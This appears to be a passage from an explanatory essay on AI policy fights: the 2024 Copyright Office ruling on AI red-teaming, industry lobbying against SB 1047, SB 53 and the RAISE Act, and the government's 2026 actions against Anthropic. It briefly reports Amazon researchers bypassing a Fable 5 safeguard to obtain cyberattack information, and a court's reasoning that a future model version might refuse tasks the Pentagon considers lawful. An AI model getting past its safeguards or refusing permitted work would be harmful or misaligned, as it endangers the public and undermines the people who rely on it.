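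In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. Her main reason, as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that harm to researchers arose "from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. If a company closes the account of a researcher who was testing its chatbot's salary advice, an exemption will not reopen it, because the company can choose its customers regardless of copyright law. Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but thought Congress or another agency was better placed to protect it. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) reports that the Office called Section 1201 "ill-suited" to settling basic policy on new technologies.

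HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the refusal was partly due to thin evidence that the ban deterred anyone. Such evidence is hard to gather, since people who drop a project on a lawyer's advice seldom leave a record. But the supporters' case was weak on this point because most of the deterrence that AI researchers had described, including those who asked the labs for safe harbours, came from terms of service and account bans rather than from copyright law.

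HackerOne had reason to call this a partial victory. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office concluded that common techniques for testing AI models do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The center runs the Hacking Policy Council, so it had an interest in reading the Office's opinion generously, and the opinion does not bind a court. Still, a company that threatened someone with Section 1201 over a cleverly worded prompt would now have to argue that the Copyright Office was wrong.

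Some testing still carries legal risk. A researcher who breaks the encryption on an AI model in a phone app to check it for bias is bypassing protection on a copyrighted program, for a purpose that may not count as security. That looks much more like the conduct Congress banned, and she has no clear exemption. The account ban that decided the 2024 case would not be an issue for her.

### The round that ends in 2027

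The next set of exemptions will take effect in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register would recommend renewing every existing exemption but one. The security research exemption is among those expected to be renewed, until October 2030. The Office has sorted the remaining requests into ten classes, and the first comments on them are due on 7 December. Petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, so researchers who want an exemption for AI and did not petition by then will have to wait for the following round.

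The exemption that must go through a full hearing lets people unlock medical devices to repair them. It was adopted in 2021 and renewed in 2024, despite opposition from manufacturers. Nathan Proctor of the consumer group PIRG, quoted by TechNation, called that opposition significant. Manufacturers say a badly repaired machine could hurt a patient, but in 2018 the Food and Drug Administration reported that many independent repairers did safe, high-quality work and that the evidence did not establish a widespread danger to public health.

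Two petitions to renew the security exemption describe continuing threats. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) stated under penalty of perjury that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting systems in the past three years. They also said that software makers had threatened journalists who reported on such work. Specter (2026), in a petition of the same name, cited a new study of researchers' experience of legal risk, which found that they still worried about the copyright act. He was one of the three MIT researchers whose analysis of Voatz's voting app the company had disputed. All three petitioners depend on the exemption, and outsiders cannot check the threats because the petitions do not name the companies. The petitions do suggest that an exemption helps researchers respond to legal threats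 but does not prevent companies from making them.

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that could change who decides on exemptions, by ending the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and making the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee. An article on Techdirt argued that the Office had never been a neutral advocate and that the change would make it more political. But the Office has twice widened the exemption for security research over the objections of several large industries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those industries had captured it.

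### Different industries behind one lock

The opponents had different reasons for opposing the exemptions. Carmakers and medical device makers earn money from repairs and lose it when somebody publicises a flaw, so they benefit from digital locks that only they may open. Film and music companies had no stake in the safety of cars or medical devices, but each exemption could make the ban on breaking their own locks a little easier to challenge. All of these businesses would lose something from an exemption and none would gain, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether the research was dangerous.

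Symantec belonged to BSA, which opposed the general exemption in the spring of 2015. That summer, Symantec told the Commerce Department that limits on sharing vulnerability research would make everyone less safe. A company can hold both views if it cares mainly about who controls the research. Customers can learn something about a company's principles by comparing its filings to different agencies.

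Government officials, who had no products to sell, were divided at first. The EPA's letter was serious evidence in 2015, and the 12-month wait gave other regulators time to prepare. The Justice Department's later support for looser conditions carries more weight than the researchers' support, because the researchers wanted to do the work and prosecutors seldom volunteer to narrow a law they enforce.

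The renewal procedure is the strongest check on companies' predictions that the security exemption would lead to piracy and accidents. In 2026, an industry harmed by the exemption could have filed evidence at little expense and forced a full hearing, as opponents of medical repair did. No one forced a hearing on security research. This does not prove that no harm occurred, but the companies that had predicted it had strong reason to report it.

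Manufacturers could instead invite researchers to test their products on terms the companies set. General Motors opened a programme for reporting flaws through HackerOne in January 2016, ten months after the industry had asked the Copyright Office to refuse an exemption for security research. Such programmes get flaws fixed, but the company decides which products are off limits, as Voatz had wanted to do.

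A trade association need only file one set of comments every three years to oppose an exemption. The researchers are few and scattered, and they have relied on university law clinics and unpaid lawyers to make their case, much as Olson's argument about small and large groups would predict.

The companies behind the leading chatbots were not among the named opponents of the 2024 request, and Google belonged to a group that supported it. This position required little of them, because an exemption from Section 1201 would not have stopped any of them from closing researchers' accounts.

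## The industry campaign against AI safety laws, 2024–2026

The hacking and copyright disputes were about whether outsiders could test a company's product. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required companies that build the most powerful AI models to test them. Most of those companies opposed the bill, as did their investors and trade groups. Over the next two years, the fight spread to other states, Congress, Brussels and the 2026 elections.

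### What SB 1047 asked of the labs

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on the same duties only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

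The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; or a comparably grave harm. Before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a plan for testing whether it could help cause such harm. The developer would also have to run the tests, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of it. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

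The attorney general could sue. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a later violation. A lab that had spent $500 million on that computing power would have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, plus damages.

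### Who took which side

Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters of objection, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders did too. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a detailed legal critique.

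OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government had the expertise to handle risks such as biological weapons, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow the industry. It supported three bills in Congress that, judging by its own description, would have required nothing of OpenAI. It said they would back a government testing institute, give researchers access to computing power and pay for AI education.

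In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood and proposed amendments. It wanted to drop a proposed state agency that would set standards, and to punish labs mainly after a catastrophe rather than for breaking rules beforehand. Legislators adopted many of the changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models that the bill would soon have covered, called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, Fortune (2024) reported.

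Anthropic's position went partly against its own interest, since the bill would have exposed it to lawsuits. But it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, and some rivals did not. It also kept its models' weights (the trained parameters) private, so the bill's hardest demands would have fallen on Meta. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had little reason to oppose a law that would cause it trouble.

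### Startups, prison and open models

Opponents' most common claim was that the bill would crush startups. A startup that built an app on somebody else's model had no duties under it, and neither did one that fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz replied that young AI companies routinely spent over $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The firm also listed three existing models as above "this threshold", but it was using the computing threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold for a new model was more than three times as high, and by public estimates none of the three had reached it. Officials could later change the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would stay.

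The founders' letter warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". At the time, the bill required executives to certify their model's risks under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify. Still, Andreessen Horowitz had a point that honest executives might fear how a prosecutor would judge their guesses. Legislators then removed the perjury clause, and the enforcement section of the final bill provided only for civil suits. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the business coalition sent out shortly before the Assembly voted, acknowledged the change.

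The same alert claimed that the bill would stop companies from releasing large open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Meta's Llama was the best-known American example. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that a developer would need a way to shut down copies it did not control, but the final text limited this duty to models the developer controlled. The sponsors' question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that a company could release any model openly if it ran the tests and reasonably judged the risk acceptable.

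But developers also had to consider how other people might modify a model, including by removing its safeguards, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified copies. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user, but Meta could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. So the alert's claim was false for a model that could not help cause a catastrophe even after being altered, but probably true for one that could help make a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone. People who think companies should not release such a model will see that as the purpose of the bill.

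### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without relying on any of these three claims. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, so it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous while burdening harmless uses of a large one (Newsom, 2024). The chamber's coalition had made the same point. That objection is hard to reconcile with the worry about startups, because a law based on risk alone would cover small companies too.

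Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave AI regulation to Washington, and he set up a group of experts to propose something better. Eight of the state's Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, had urged him to veto the bill. The public record doesn't establish whether the industry's campaign decided the outcome.

### Narrower laws

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the experts' report. By September 2025 he had narrowed it further in response to opposition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

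Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both trade groups, still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wanted more changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, and she negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before signing it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

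| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must amount to reasonable care | Company decides the content | Company decides the content |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
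| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the large labs published the required plans. This changed little for them, since most had already promised to do so. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law. Companies write the plans themselves, which gives them an advantage in disputes over what the plans require. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan called for. OpenAI answered that the plan required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

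Outsiders can check little else so far, because the law keeps incident reports confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

### One national rule, or none

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported this moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties publicly opposed it. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

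President Trump then turned to an executive order, which on 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration judged too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to do that. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reported that the department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state laws.

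The companies have a good argument for a single national rule. A lab releases the same model everywhere and cannot easily build a separate version for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country. State officials also lack the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons. And compliance has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for small companies. If lawyers and paperwork cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that takes in $10 million.

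This supports a federal law with exemptions for small firms, but not the moratorium, which would have set aside state rules without a federal replacement, much as the banking agencies had done with state mortgage laws. The patchwork of state laws is also less burdensome than the companies had feared. Both state laws exempt small firms, and a lab could meet both deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

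### Ninety days become thirty

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order that would have asked labs to let the government examine their most capable models for cybersecurity risks before release. He said the order could "get in the way" of American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

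In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked for 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying had reduced this from 90. The review is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing scheme.

Ninety days is a long time for companies that release new models every few months, so the objection may have been reasonable. But outsiders can't judge it, because the executives made their case in private. With SB 1047, anyone could check the companies' letters against the bill and find the mistakes in them.

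### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

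The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, which opposes federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). A spokesman for the network has said that Anthropic restricted the gift to educating the public. By late June the committees on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents about $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

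Much of that money went to the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

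Leading the Future did badly in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's general election money went to safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries' committees together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed also lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that year (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so it is hard to separate the effect of AI money from the swing against the president's party.

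### Brussels stops the clock

European companies ran a similar campaign with more success. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI lab Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. A group of startup founders and investors made a similar appeal. The Commission first refused, but in November it proposed a delay. An amendment in 2026 moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028.

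The companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, and the Commission gave the same reason for its delay. The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to SB 53, but those rules took effect on time in August 2025. The Europeans got a delay with an end date where outsiders could confirm their complaint, whereas the American moratorium would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress wrote a rule of its own.

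### Where the front broke

The laws would have cost the labs money, exposed them to legal risk, and reduced the value of investors' holdings. The people with the most to gain were the future victims of a disaster that may never happen, and they cannot organise. Citation Needed's *Public First* records that some critics think Anthropic promotes rules that would benefit itself. SB 53 gives that view only limited support, since the law spares small competitors and binds Anthropic as tightly as it binds Google.

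Experts outside the companies disagreed about SB 1047. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose startup had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. So did academics at seven University of California campuses, according to CalChamber (2024). Many academics rely on open models, so they also had some stake in the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, backed the bill.

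Companies also predicted that developers would leave California. SB 53 is too mild to test that prediction, but Wiener recalled that businesses had said the same about the state's 2018 privacy law and then stayed. Anthropic's amendments were the most useful alternative offered, because legislators could adopt them line by line.

By Olson's reasoning, the election donations are better evidence than the letters of how much the donors cared. That applies to Anthropic as much as to Andreessen and Horowitz. The size of a donation cannot show whether the donor was motivated by profit or conviction.

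Anthropic and Musk did not join the coalition against SB 1047, but within two years Musk's company was challenging a state AI law in court. In Europe, the head of Siemens declined to sign the July letter because he thought its demands were too modest. OpenAI moved toward supporting regulation. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, welcomed New York's much weaker law in 2025, and was among the labs asking for limits in late 2026.

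## Washington's 2026 actions against Anthropic and who opposed them

In 2026 the Trump administration acted twice against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In March the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. These orders hurt one lab and gave its rivals a chance to take its customers. Support from those rivals would therefore be more surprising, and better evidence, than their shared opposition to a law like SB 1047, which would have burdened every large lab.

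### The two uses in dispute

American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million while the limits were in force.

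In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons that fight without human control and on mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. For instance, a government can lawfully buy commercial records, but it needs many analysts to turn them into a profile of one person. An AI model could build such profiles of everybody.

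On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which, read literally, barred military contractors from using Claude even for unrelated work.

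The formal orders, dated 3 March, were narrower, barring Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on those systems. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. It seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

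### What the Pentagon feared

Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that nobody can fully inspect what a language model has learned, so the department would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile company. He warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. In a later court statement, he said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but the department would have had to call the company each time to ask for one.

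He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might one day cut the military off. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that he had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

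There is a serious argument against letting a supplier decide how the military uses its products. An officer with seconds to stop a missile cannot call a supplier for permission, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank with close ties to Trump, argued that a company may turn down the government's business but cannot both become part of its military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

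That is a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. But the label also stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

### Employees, Microsoft and the trade groups

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco and Washington. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They called the label an "improper and arbitrary use of power" that would harm the whole American industry (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government*, 2026). They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, both of which competed with Anthropic.

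In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) wrote that cancelling the contract would have been fine, but that the label was a "retributive action which helps nobody". He had considered the risk to his career and expected it to be small. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had urged their own companies to refuse the same two uses, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon agreement.

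Microsoft (2026) filed in its own name on 10 March and asked the California court only for a temporary pause. It sold the Pentagon products that included Claude. The department had allowed itself six months to stop using Claude but gave contractors no such period, so Microsoft would have had to start rebuilding those products immediately. It also feared for its other contracts. The government had publicly used a related power only once, against a foreign company, and Microsoft did not want such powers to become a way to win disputes with American suppliers.

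Microsoft also agreed with Anthropic on the substance, writing that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or to start a war without human control. It pointed to OpenAI's agreement as a sign that a compromise was possible. Its financial interests were mixed. It had agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, but it also owned a large stake in OpenAI, which was taking over some of Anthropic's business.

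Four trade groups filed in both courts: TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association. CCIA had fought key recovery in the 1990s, and the software association had lobbied to preserve the hacking act. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over contract terms into a security finding without following the procedure Congress required, and that if it could do that to Anthropic, it could do it to any supplier.

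The groups' members also did not know what the label required of them. If an engineer had used Claude to draft code that was now running in a Pentagon system, her employer could not tell whether it had to rewrite the code. The groups added that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, and that their members wanted to keep their own freedom to speak. They openly acknowledged that their members could lose contracts or have to pay to rebuild products.

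Crowell & Moring wrote both Microsoft's brief and the trade groups' brief, and two of its lawyers worked on both, so the briefs are much closer to one opinion than to two separate ones.

### One label, two laws

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin suspended the label applied under that law in March and struck it down on 27 August.

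The evidence in Lin's court showed that after delivering a model, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see how the military used it. The government backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, largely because the company had criticized it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She thought officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and agencies were discussing the use of its newest model only weeks afterwards.

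The appeals court reached the opposite result under a 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held on 25 September that the law covers anybody who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever the motive. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. A future version might therefore refuse a task that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary.

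This is a better argument than Michael's because it does not depend on a secret way in. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and would probably catch an obvious refusal, but they might miss one that appeared only in unusual circumstances. The judges also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive. They thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

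Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read the word as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion. On that reading, a company that openly states its conditions is doing the opposite. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

For now the label under the 2018 law stands, and it keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for them. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as continuing in November. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier suspension was still open in October. The dispute has also spread beyond Anthropic. Chatham House reports that a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts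 with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

### What the support for Anthropic was worth

Most of the companies that filed had been Anthropic's customers or partners and would have had to pay to replace Claude, so their support is less surprising than a rival's would have been. The employees' brief is closer to a statement against interest, because their employers could gain from Anthropic's exclusion and some of the signers presumably owned shares in those employers.

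The best evidence came from supporters of Anthropic with no commercial interest in the dispute. The ACLU backed the company in its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), though so did the industry-funded Chamber of Progress. Anthropic also had the support of 149 former judges. Support from retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services carried more weight on the security question, since their careers would incline them to trust the Pentagon. Thayer filed the only brief for the government in the Washington case, and the government still won. Briefs may show how widely people disapprove of a decision, but they cannot settle what a statute means.

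The lawsuit forced the government to produce its reasons, so outsiders could check the main factual dispute unusually well. The accusation of a back door did not hold up. Trade groups predicted that technology companies would hesitate to work for the government, but there is little evidence of that so far. OpenAI signed up within hours, although a smaller supplier with fewer lawyers might be more cautious.

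Anthropic's supporters could point to an obvious alternative, which was for the government to end the contract and hire another company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Anthropic suffered by far the most for its position, and it gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Microsoft took a smaller risk by publicly opposing a major customer.

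Google, Amazon and OpenAI did not file briefs as companies in the Washington case. Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic and sold services to the Pentagon. A trade group's brief lets a company in that position object without signing its own name.

### Three weeks in June

In April Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos that it considered too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, about 200 by June, so they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On Tuesday 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying abilities, but its safeguards passed certain requests, including many about hacking, to a weaker model. The approved organisations were to receive Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

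Amazon researchers testing Fable found that they could bypass a safeguard and obtain information useful in a cyberattack, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said that other labs' models worried him too.

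On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A source close to Anthropic said there had been no earlier warning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which had worried security researchers in 2015. Under this rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to their home country. The rule mostly concerns technical know-how and source code. Foreign users of Fable received only the model's answers, not its code or trained parameters, but the June order still covered them.

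An online service rarely knows its customers' nationality, and some of Anthropic's employees were foreign. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies, but Fable stayed off. The same day OpenAI said it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI was following a request from the administration.

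Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable was back online the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most capable models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is and deciding how a company should respond. It is unclear which of these promises the government had demanded.

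### Why officials might have been right to act

Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable was safe to sell only if its safeguards held, and one of the company's investors had bypassed one of them within days. Officials feared that hostile governments or criminals would do the same, and they were particularly worried about China. They could hardly judge in one afternoon whether the bypass was trivial. The testing scheme Trump had signed ten days earlier was voluntary, so officials could not use it to stop a release. An export order allowed them to do so, and the department lifted the order once it was satisfied.

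The form of the order is harder to defend. It applied to users by nationality, so if Anthropic had found a way to sort its customers, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Denmark could not. The deadline was too short to repair a model or even to argue about the evidence. The government published neither Amazon's findings nor its own assessment.

A shutdown would probably cost Amazon more than it gained, although its part looks suspicious because it sells AI models that compete with Claude. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its cloud business also sold access to Claude. Amazon's researchers also went to Anthropic first. Jassy may have been worried about the danger, or he may have wanted to make sure nobody could later accuse Amazon of hiding it. The details most favorable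 to Amazon come from people close to the company. Amazon told Axios that it does not discuss its security conversations with governments.

Jassy's call is credible evidence that the flaw existed because his company had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic did not deny the flaw, but called the bypass narrow. The call is much weaker evidence that Fable was more dangerous than its competitors, and by Nolan's account Jassy did not say that it was.

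### The security chiefs' letter

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signers that evening. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. The total then reached nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

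Employees of Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom were among the signatories, but everyone signed as an individual, not on behalf of a company. If OpenAI or Google took a position on the order, the position attracted little notice. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests that the company preferred to cooperate.

The signers claimed that other models could do what had alarmed the government, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no American order could withdraw. Stamos said officials were worried about Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which are useful to both defenders and attackers, as the Wassenaar dispute had shown. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help.

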